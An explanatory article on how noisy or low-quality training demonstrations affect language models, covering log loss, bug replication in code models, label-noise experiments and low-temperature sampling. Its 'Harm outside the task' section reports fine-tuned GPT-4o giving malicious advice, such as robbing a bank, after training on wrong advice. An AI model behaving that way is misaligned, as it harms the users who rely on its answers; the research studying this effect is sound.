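# Training language models on noisy or low-quality demonstrations

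## Why does a model trained to imitate text also imitate the bad text?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. After "The kettle is on the", a decent English model assigns a high probability to "stove", a lower one to "table" and almost none to "of". Sampling generates text by picking the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

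The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a neural network whose internal numbers are random, feed it existing text, and adjust the numbers a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the text is a huge mixture of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document plausibly but has no particular tendency to give useful answers. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller collection, typically prompts paired with answers that show the behaviour they want. Both stages use the same arithmetic and treat each text as a demonstration for the model to imitate.

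Most commercial assistants then go through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage does not train the model to imitate text, so results about imitation only partly apply to finished assistants.

Much of what people write is not worth imitating. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things that pretraining teaches a model to reproduce. Fine-tuning datasets are cleaner, but the people who write the answers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes misread the question.

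### Kinds of bad example

A bad example is a demonstration that the developers would not want the model to produce, so whether an example is bad depends on how the model will be used. A lie told by a character in a novel does no harm in the training data of a model for writing fiction, but it does a good deal of harm in the data of a model for answering medical questions.

Some bad examples contain false claims, such as a confident paragraph explaining that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Such text can be fluent, well spelled and common, so a reader can't tell from the writing alone that it is false. Other examples are careless, such as a muddled sentence or a loop that stops one step early, and a reader can often tell what the author intended. These two kinds overlap, since a function that runs but returns the wrong number is careless and also, in effect, a false statement.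 Harmful text, such as insults or a private person's home address, may be accurate and well written, but it is objectionable to produce it at all.

A mismatched answer is one that does not fit its prompt. For example, a prompt that asks how to poach an egg might be paired with a correct explanation of how to boil one. The prompt and the answer are each fine on their own, so a check that looks only at the answer will miss the problem. Other bad text is meaningless, such as navigation menus, garbled characters, or the same line repeated hundreds of times.

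Developers who fine-tune a model usually count only the tokens of the answer toward the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to imitate faults in the prompt. A misspelled, rambling question paired with a clear, correct answer is a good example, because it trains the model to answer badly written questions well, and people will ask plenty of them. If the answer is rambling and wrong, the example is bad even when the question is well written.

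Pretraining normally doesn't separate the text a model learns to predict from the text it uses as context. The model is trained to predict each token on a web page, and then uses that token as context for predicting what follows. So if a page has a mistake in its opening paragraph, the model learns the mistake and also learns what sort of text tends to come after one.

### What the training objective rewards

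Standard training is maximum likelihood: it makes the demonstrations as probable as possible under the model. In practice developers minimise an equivalent quantity, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the training text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The log loss of a text is therefore a sum over its tokens, where q stands for the model:

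loss of a text = − Σ log q(token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds no loss. The loss is 0.69 nats at probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at zero. Because the loss rises so steeply near zero, a model incurs a large loss if it gives almost no probability to something the data contain.

Now average over all the text. Write p(x) for the share of a text x in the distribution that the training data come from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the model q has to approximate p, and they write the standard objective as the expected log loss:

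L(q) = − Σ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p(x) log p(x), splits this into two parts:

L(q) = − Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The part that involves only p is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) from the data to the model, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when q = p, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution exactly. If 3% of the answers to some question in the data are false, the model with the lowest possible loss answers that question falsely 3% of the time.

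The training objective has no term for quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) identified this flaw in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observing that models have an incentive to put probability on every human demonstration, including low-quality ones. The loss is lowest when a model gives bad text the same share of probability as it has in the training data, and giving it either more or less raises the loss.

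A small example shows how much. Suppose that the training data hold ten answers to one prompt, of which seven are good, two are careless and one is false. To keep the arithmetic short, treat all the answers of one kind as identical. The data distribution is then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and several models that someone might want or fear have these losses:

| Model | Good | Careless | False | Log loss (nats) |
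|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the data | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Doubles the false answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Cuts the false answer to 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Nearly always good | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Always good | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The model that copies the data has a loss of 0.80 nats, which is the entropy of the data. The model that has almost stopped giving the false answer, and gives the good one instead, would be better for any user, but training penalises it because its loss is 0.95 nats. Its loss on each of the seven good demonstrations is lower than the copy's, at 0.24 nats against 0.36. But its loss on the one false demonstration is 4.6 nats against the copy's 2.3, which outweighs the gain on the good ones. The model that is nearly always good has an even higher loss. Giving the false answer twice as often also raises the loss, though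 by less, because this measure penalises overproducing a text less than neglecting it.

In the simplest set-up, the network has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the model's probability for that answer minus the answer's share in the data. For the model with the reduced probability of the false answer, the slope is 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 for the false answer and 0.79 − 0.70 = +0.09 for the good one. Training moves each score against its slope, so the next update raises the false answer's score and lowers the good one's. Updates continue this way until the probabilities return to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

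Real networks do not land exactly on the optimum, because they learn from a finite sample and a network too limited to fit good and bad text at once has to compromise between them. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect roughly the right proportions anyway. They consider the outputs to which a base model gives more than some threshold probability. If the group's total probability in the model differs from its total in the data, scaling the whole group up or down would lower the loss, so the totals will match in a flexible enough network at a minimum of the loss. They point to GPT-4, whose pretrained version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to answers matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning they matched less well. The argument applies to the group's total, so it does not guarantee that each falsehood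 gets exactly the probability it has in the data.

The main result of Kalai and colleagues is that a calibrated base model will produce some errors even if its training data contains none. For example, nothing in the data distinguishes an obscure person's real birthday from 364 plausible alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models also copy errors from their data, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out" and consider too obvious to need a formal treatment. They add that later training removes some of these copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

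When training text is public, researchers can check whether a model favours the faults in it. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues took 16,899 one-line bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a public code collection that formed all or part of the tested models' training data. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the two versions, using the geometric mean over tokens, which ranks texts in the same order as average log loss per token. StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the collection, but in 44% when only the bug was. The figure fell from 64% to 47% for Mellum-4B and from 54% to 44% for SmolLM3.

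When the models had to write the line themselves, they reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, and most often where the collection had contained only the bug. This happened even though the fix appeared alone in the collection about twice as often as the bug did. But every test prompt came from a place where a programmer had written the bug, so the preceding code already made the bug more likely. For two thirds of the pairs, the collection contained neither version, so the models cannot have copied the line from it. The bugs that appeared alone had also lasted longest before anyone corrected them, 14,152 commits on average, which suggests that they were unusually natural-looking mistakes. When the two versions were compared by their least probable token instead, the models favoured the fix in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs, whatever the collection had contained. The shift in average loss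 is good evidence that exposure to a fault matters, but the raw rate of buggy output is weaker evidence.

### How small rates add up

Even a low rate of faults per sentence can leave most documents with at least one fault. If a model puts a fault into 2% of its sentences, independently of the others, a text of 50 sentences has no faults with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so about 64% of such texts contain at least one.

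*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for tasks in which one wrong step spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, which falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. At a fault rate of 2% per sentence, a text of about 34 sentences has an even chance of having no faults. At 1%, that length doubles to about 69 sentences, so a small drop in an already low fault rate can make much longer clean texts possible.

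Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and it assumes a constant rate and no corrections along the way. It also assumes that faults occur independently. A text of 50 sentences at a 2% rate contains one fault on average, whether or not the sentences are independent. But if faults bunch together, because a few writers are careless and most are not, fewer texts contain any. In the extreme case, 2% of texts have a fault in every sentence and the rest have none, whereas under independence 64% of texts would have at least one. Real text lies somewhere between, and a good imitator reproduces the bunching along with the rate. To do that, it has to base its probabilities on what it can infer about the writer from the text so far.

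### The prompt as evidence of quality

The optimum q = p holds for each context separately. A model with the lowest possible loss matches the data after this particular prompt, and a carelessly written prompt has, in the training data, mostly careless continuations. With k for the kind of writer, the distribution that the model has to match is

p(next text | context) = Σ p(k | context) · p(next text | context, k)

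where the sum runs over the kinds of writer. The network need not contain any explicit representation of writers. If it matches the data, it behaves as if it had worked out this sum.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 80% of programmers are careful and have bugs in 5% of their functions, while the other 20% are careless and have bugs in 40%. With no other information, the probability that the next function has a bug is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 12%. After three buggy functions in a row, the author is almost certainly careless (over 99%), and the probability of a bug in the fourth is about 40%. After three correct functions, that probability is 7%, so a clean prompt lowers the rate of bugs but does not bring it to zero.

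Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, an early family of models that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. They predicted that a model prompted with confused or insecure code would write more of the same, regardless of what it was capable of. They used HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems with automatic tests, and for 30 of the problems they wrote a subtly buggy solution that ran without errors but returned a wrong answer. They then placed three solved problems before each new one, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, and measured how often Codex's code passed the tests on 158 problems. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favors the most probable code.

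Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. A comment instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Prompts with no solved problems also gave worse results than prompts with correct solutions. The gap grew with size because the training objective rewards fitting the data, and a larger model fits it more closely, including the tendency of buggy code to follow buggy code.

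Chen and colleagues argued that the model did not fail for lack of ability, since it wrote better code after better examples. Buggy prompts might also hurt performance simply because they are unusual input. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Their three conditions (correct solutions, buggy solutions, and no solutions) cannot rule it out, because none of them used prompts that were unusual but correct.

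### Tests on newer models

Codex, an older model, was trained entirely by imitation, and its largest version solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) compared single-line completions in ordinary code and bug-prone code. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 45.42% right in ordinary code but only 22.89% in bug-prone code, where another 32.6% of its completions were buggy. Bug-prone code may be harder for both people and models, so imitation might not explain the whole drop.

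The closest modern counterpart to the Codex experiment does test whether any unusual addition to the prompt has the same effect. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 145 programming tasks built from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. In each task, a model has to rewrite a missing piece of code with no hint that security is at stake. Tests then check whether the code works, and a real attack checks whether it is safe. In 74 of the tasks, the project also contained insecure code that handles the same untrusted input without protection. Yu and colleagues inserted one such example into a prompt that also showed the proper protection, and left everything else unchanged. Across three models, the share of outputs that worked but were vulnerable to the attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points,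 which suggests that the harm came from the example's content rather than from the presence of extra code.

Models copy good examples in the same way. One of the tasks was to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. When given any of four kinds of prompt that contained no check for a width of zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed all the tests but failed on a zero-width image in every run. When the prompt included a neighbouring routine that made the check for another image format, GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was safe in every run.

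An effect of 6.3 points is modest compared with the base rate. With only the target file in the prompt, the six models in the full study produced working but exploitable code in 44.3% of attempts and secure code in only 12.6%. Most of the insecure code needed no added example. Yu and colleagues also recorded what coding agents found when they searched a project on their own before writing code. Agents that had opened an insecure example produced working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% of the other runs. This larger gap is only a correlation, because the agents chose what to open.

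*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools with experiments of its own, seems to contradict this, but its conclusion is stronger than its test allows. It gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, either a vulnerable function or its patched version, and checked the code they then wrote for the same flaw. The vulnerable version raised the rate of flaws by between 1.0% and 5.5%, which was not statistically significant (p > 0.31), and the survey concludes that models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example. But with 200 functions in each condition and a base rate of about 45%, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of the size that Yu and colleagues found. An average of 47.8 flaws per model appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after the patched one, which leans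 toward imitation. The experiment does make a large effect from one bad example unlikely.

Untidy but working code in a prompt need not make a model's own code less correct. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of software projects that behaved identically but differed in how cleanly they were written, and ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, 660 times in all. The agent passed the hidden tests equally often on the cleaner and the untidier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited. The tests checked only what the software did, so a patch in the same untidy style would have passed, and the result leaves open whether untidy code leads the agent to write more of it.

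The prompt effect also occurs outside code, and errors in a model's own output can trigger it. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then edited the conversation history to make a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect when the history was error-free, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. A chance error can therefore make later errors more likely, which the simple formula for 50 sentences leaves out.

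Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to match the preceding text and trained them to aim for doing the task correctly instead. A simpler possibility they mention is that these models work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models too. That remedy is hard to apply to programming, because the surrounding code is also the best guide to what the project needs.

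## How much harm do bad training examples do?

Researchers can measure the harm directly by corrupting a known share of a good training set and training one model on each version. Such experiments have found effects ranging from no harm to complete failure. Much of the variation comes from differences in how much of the text the model learns to produce is wrong and whether the errors are consistent across examples.

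### Faults in the input and faults in the target

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares how three kinds of fault in training examples affect three models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The models learned to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, to answer questions from a passage, or to translate English into French. Each training set had 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and the researchers spoiled 20%, 30% or 40% of them.

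One type of fault replaced the target, which is the text the model has to produce. Reviews got the opposite label, questions got an unrelated answer, and English sentences got an unrelated translation. The other two types changed only the input, putting typing errors into about 10% of the words or grammatical errors, such as "the food were terrible", into about 15%. All models were then tested on clean data. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy for reviews, overlap with the right answer for questions, and overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

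| Task | Model | Clean data | Target replaced, 20% | 30% | 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
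| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Replacing targets lowered the score in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, task and share of targets replaced. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 classified reviews only slightly better than chance. Errors in the input changed scores by less than three points in either direction, apart from one odd jump of 8.5 points for GPT-2. As is usual in fine-tuning, only the target counted toward the loss. The study didn't test typing errors in the targets, which a model would presumably learn to imitate.

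The direction of the effect is well supported, but the size of any single drop in the table is uncertain. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the review labels flipped than with 20% or none, and better at questions with 40% of the answers replaced than with 30%. Random variation between training runs can easily produce such reversals. The experimenters repeated Llama-2's run on 40% flipped labels with three other random seeds, which change the order of the data and some starting values, and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%.

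The damage also depends on which labels are flipped. Flipping the labels of especially influential examples cut GPT-2's accuracy to 75.5%, the figure in the table, while flipping 40% of labels at random left it at 82.3%. Ordinary mistakes may therefore do less damage than the table suggests.

In principle, random flips at these rates need not lower accuracy, because the tests used each model's most probable output. A model that matched the data exactly would still give the right label a probability of 0.6 when 40% of labels are wrong. Real models learn from a limited sample and can memorise individual wrong labels, so they need some margin for error. That margin, measured as the log-odds in favour of the right label, falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at 20% flips to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at 40%, so a much smaller error in what the model has learned can change its answer. This would explain why Qwen2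 lost 3.7 points at 20%, 12.8 at 30% and 36.7 at 40%, and why Llama-2's results at 40% depended so heavily on the seed.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* by putting the same kind of fault in either the inputs or the targets. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 32 or 1,024 sentence pairs, replacing all the inputs or all the targets with poor machine translations, made either sentence by sentence or word by word. Poor targets cut translation quality sharply. Poor inputs did much less harm and sometimes helped. Clean pairs that all had English as the target could teach the model that its task was to write English, and noise in the input seemed to weaken this effect.

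When Llama-2 was trained on word-by-word translations into German, it translated literally even in directions it had not been trained on. For example, it translated a German complaint into English as "The find I honestly said very annoying." The same fault did less harm in Hausa, a language in which Llama-2 had little ability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model could not detect the fault well enough to imitate it. More capable models can be better at imitating faults, and buggy prompts did more harm to the larger versions of Codex.

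### Faults that agree with one another

Older translation research shows that the harm depends heavily on whether the faults follow a pattern. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) trained German-to-English systems from scratch on about 83 million tokens per language. They kept all the clean data and added bad sentence pairs equal to between 5% and 100% of its size. The system trained on clean data alone scored 27.2 BLEU.

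Doubling the training data by adding randomly mismatched sentence pairs lowered the translation score by only 1.9 points. German sentences paired with copies of themselves did far more harm. Adding 5% of these cut the score to 17.6, and adding 100% cut it to 3.2. With 20% added, the system returned 60% of the test sentences untranslated. When both sides of the added pairs were in English, the score fell by at most 0.5 points, because the targets were still English sentences.

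A model can learn the same simple rule from every copy, whereas each mismatched pair shows it a different wrong translation, so none of those translations gains much probability. In the mildest case, copies made up less than 5% of the data, and a model that matched the data would copy less than 5% of the time if its output were sampled. These systems instead used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole output. If a sentence has fifty equally good translations, each has a probability of about 1.9%, so the copy is the most probable output at 4.8%. Khayrallah and Koehn cite work by Ott and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that work, beam search returned copies more often than they occurred in the training data, and copies did more harm when the search was wider. Overfitting probably contributed too, because scores on development text first rose during training and then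 fell.

Real web data mixes both kinds of fault. In a sample of 200 sentence pairs from a web crawl, Khayrallah and Koehn judged 41% mismatched, 4% untranslated, and only 23% acceptable. Adding an equal amount of this crawl to the clean data cut the score to 17.3. An older statistical system, which did not learn to copy, improved slightly when given the same data.

### Wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning

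A flipped label is wrong in its entirety, but a long answer can be wrong in one place and sound everywhere else. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, studied reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Developers often fine-tune one model on another's traces, and usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each and checked only the final answers. This gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned four models on each group separately and tested them on five sets of maths problems. With the standard log loss, the average accuracies were:

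| Model | Before training | Correct traces only | Incorrect traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these models and two versions of the loss, training on incorrect traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy that correct traces gave, and 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained models. For Llama-3.1 under the standard loss, the share of the improvement was lower, at about 79%. The gap between correct and incorrect traces was similarly small with science questions instead of maths problems, and with traces written by Google's Gemma 3.

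One of the problems is to find the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. One incorrect trace shows this cancellation correctly but starts counting from 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2. Most of its tokens are still worth imitating. The traces average about 1,300 tokens, and the loss is a sum over tokens, so an error that affects 20 of them leaves more than 98% of the training signal intact. In the review task, the label is the whole target, so flipping it leaves nothing correct to imitate. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though the review study found severe harm with 40% wrong targets and the math study found little with 100%.

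Training mainly made an existing ability more reliable, so the models had less to learn than the table suggests. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, although only 19.1% of its individual attempts succeeded. After training on either group of traces, it solved about 70% at least once. Nor did the model memorise the wrong answers. Training on incorrect traces raised its accuracy on the training problems themselves from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for correct traces.

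When correct traces were scarce, adding incorrect ones helped. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% when the set also included 2,560 incorrect ones. The larger set had six times as many examples, so this shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding no data, but not that it is better than adding more correct ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

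The main comparison may slightly overstate how useful the incorrect traces are. There were 16% more of them, and they presumably came more often from hard problems. A competent model also wrote them, and Yu, Liang and colleagues say that many were nearly correct, so their result doesn't cover contradictory or rambling reasoning.

### How harm grows with the share of bad examples

It can take a high share of wrong answers to severely damage a larger model. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, the quality of the model's answers rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. In coding, it improved more gradually. GPT-4o could answer 96% to 100% of the test questions before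 fine-tuning, so a minority of correct examples may have been enough to preserve this ability.

Ouyang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much small shares of wrong data matter. In their results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect examples insignificant, but in their abstract they describe a dramatic loss of performance. Their experiment can't show which description is right, because they did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct data. They compared their models with GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so any gap between it and the model trained on 90% correct data could come from the wrong examples or from the fine-tuning itself.

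For small models trained from scratch, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, estimated how the loss depends on both the amount of text and its quality. They corrupted up to half of the text samples by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones. With D for the number of training tokens and Q for the share of clean samples, the part of the loss that depends on the data was roughly proportional to

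1 / (D^0.40 · Q^0.40)

Because the two exponents are nearly equal, corrupting half the samples did about as much harm as removing them. Random corruption mostly just made the affected text useless, whereas the copied sentences in the translation experiment made the model worse even though all the clean data was still there. Real junk text in pretraining data may follow patterns, as the copied sentences did, so this formula may not apply to it.

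### Harm outside the task

Bad training examples can cause harm that tests of the trained task miss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not do this. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. When correct and incorrect advice were mixed, the effect depended on the share that was incorrect.

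Wang and colleagues traced much of the behaviour to a pattern of activity inside the network that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of writer it is imitating. Thousands of harmful answers are evidence of a malicious writer as well as of particular false claims. But the advice was synthetic and deliberately wrong. With data written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 good examples were enough to remove the effect.

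### Learning which annotators to trust

When several people label the data, their faults often follow the person. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use this to estimate how reliable each annotator is during fine-tuning, without any correct labels to check against. Their method treats each label as either the model's own prediction or a random guess among the K options:

P(label) = β · q(label) + (1 − β) / K

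Here q is the model's probability for the label and β is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The formula reduces the influence of labels that look like guesses. Compared with ordinary training, each label's pull on the model is multiplied by

β · q(label) / [ β · q(label) + (1 − β) / K ]

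With two options and a label to which the model assigns 80% probability, this weight is 0.94 if β is 0.9, but only 0.15 if β is 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues first tested REALM with three simulated annotators, one of whom was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Each question was labeled by one of the three, so about 63% of all labels were wrong. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the wrong labels were spread over three options, and the right answer was still the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuning of Flan-T5 Large, a 780-million-parameter model, reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% when every label was correct. On PIQA, which has only two options, a wrong label could only be the other option. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 26.3%, far worse than guessing, compared with 77.8% with correct labels. The same error rate did far more damage when each question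 had only one wrong option. REALM reached 69.7% on OpenBookQA and 76.5% on PIQA.

REALM also worked with labels from real crowd workers. On Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, with one label per comment, Flan-T5 Base scored 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 92.4% with REALM. With all the labels available, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for taking a majority vote before training and 91.6% for an established method that estimates each annotator's error rates beforehand. The experimenters chose the 150 most and 150 least accurate workers as annotators, which favours a method that estimates differences between annotators. On a set of emotion labels from trained annotators of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

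REALM's reliability estimates (β) rank the simulated annotators correctly, but they don't accurately measure how often each one is right. On PIQA, the annotator who was right 90% of the time got a β of only 0.28. REALM also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to free-form demonstrations.

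## Can careful sampling produce better text than the training examples?

A model that matches its training data gives bad answers as often as the data do, but only if developers sample from its probabilities unchanged. Without further training, they can change how they pick tokens, usually by lowering the temperature. Under some conditions, this makes the output better than anything a single demonstrator could have written.

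### How temperature reshapes the output

A language model first gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature τ divides the scores before the conversion. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula, in which u is a token's logit:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ / τ)

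This is equivalent to raising every original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, so a token that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

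The prompt discussed earlier has seven good answers, two careless ones and one false one in the training data. If each kind of answer is a single token, a model that copies the data gives the false answer 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, 1.9% at 0.5 and 0.04% at 0.25. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model, so it will give the false answer 10% of the time again if someone sets the temperature back to 1.

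### A vote among the demonstrators

When many people supply the data, the probability of an answer is the share of them who would give it. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is like picking one of these people at random and copying their answer. Greedy decoding is like holding a vote and always giving the winning answer.

Suppose the demonstrators are chess players facing the same position. The table shows how often a model that matches their play makes the best move in three invented cases. The players' errors are spread evenly over six moves in the first case and ten in the second. In the third, everyone who errs makes the same mistake.

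| Temperature | 70% play the best move, errors scattered | 30% play the best move, errors scattered | 40% play the best move, 60% share one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 97% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At a low temperature, a model can pick the best move even if most players missed it, as long as they chose it more often than any other single move. Players who are wrong 70% of the time can therefore produce a model that is right every time, if their mistakes are different enough. But if 60% of them make the same mistake, the model repeats it every time. The result depends on how the players' choices divide in each position, so a group that is right 70% of the time on average may still outvote its best players in the hard positions.

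In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into theorems and tested it on real chess games. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher on average than the best demonstrator it learned from. Their first theorem shows that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 if the model fits the data perfectly and each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any question. The model's average score then equals the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

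By the second theorem, sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when the model's most probable answers score higher on average than the best demonstrator's. This condition mostly restates the problem, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it holds in two cases, and both proofs depend on errors being random. One case is a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. The other is a group of specialists who are each perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, provided that the test covers at least two areas. For example, with three specialists, equal areas and ten possible answers, each specialist is right 40% of the time overall. The model gives the right answer to any question a probability of 40% and each wrong answer less than 7%, so greedy decoding is always right.

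### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained small models, with 50 million parameters, on chess games from Lichess. The training data contained only a text record of each game's moves and result, with no statement of the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels.

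At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded those limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The exact ratings are less certain than the overall result, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate Stockfish's rating at each level from games against other chess bots.

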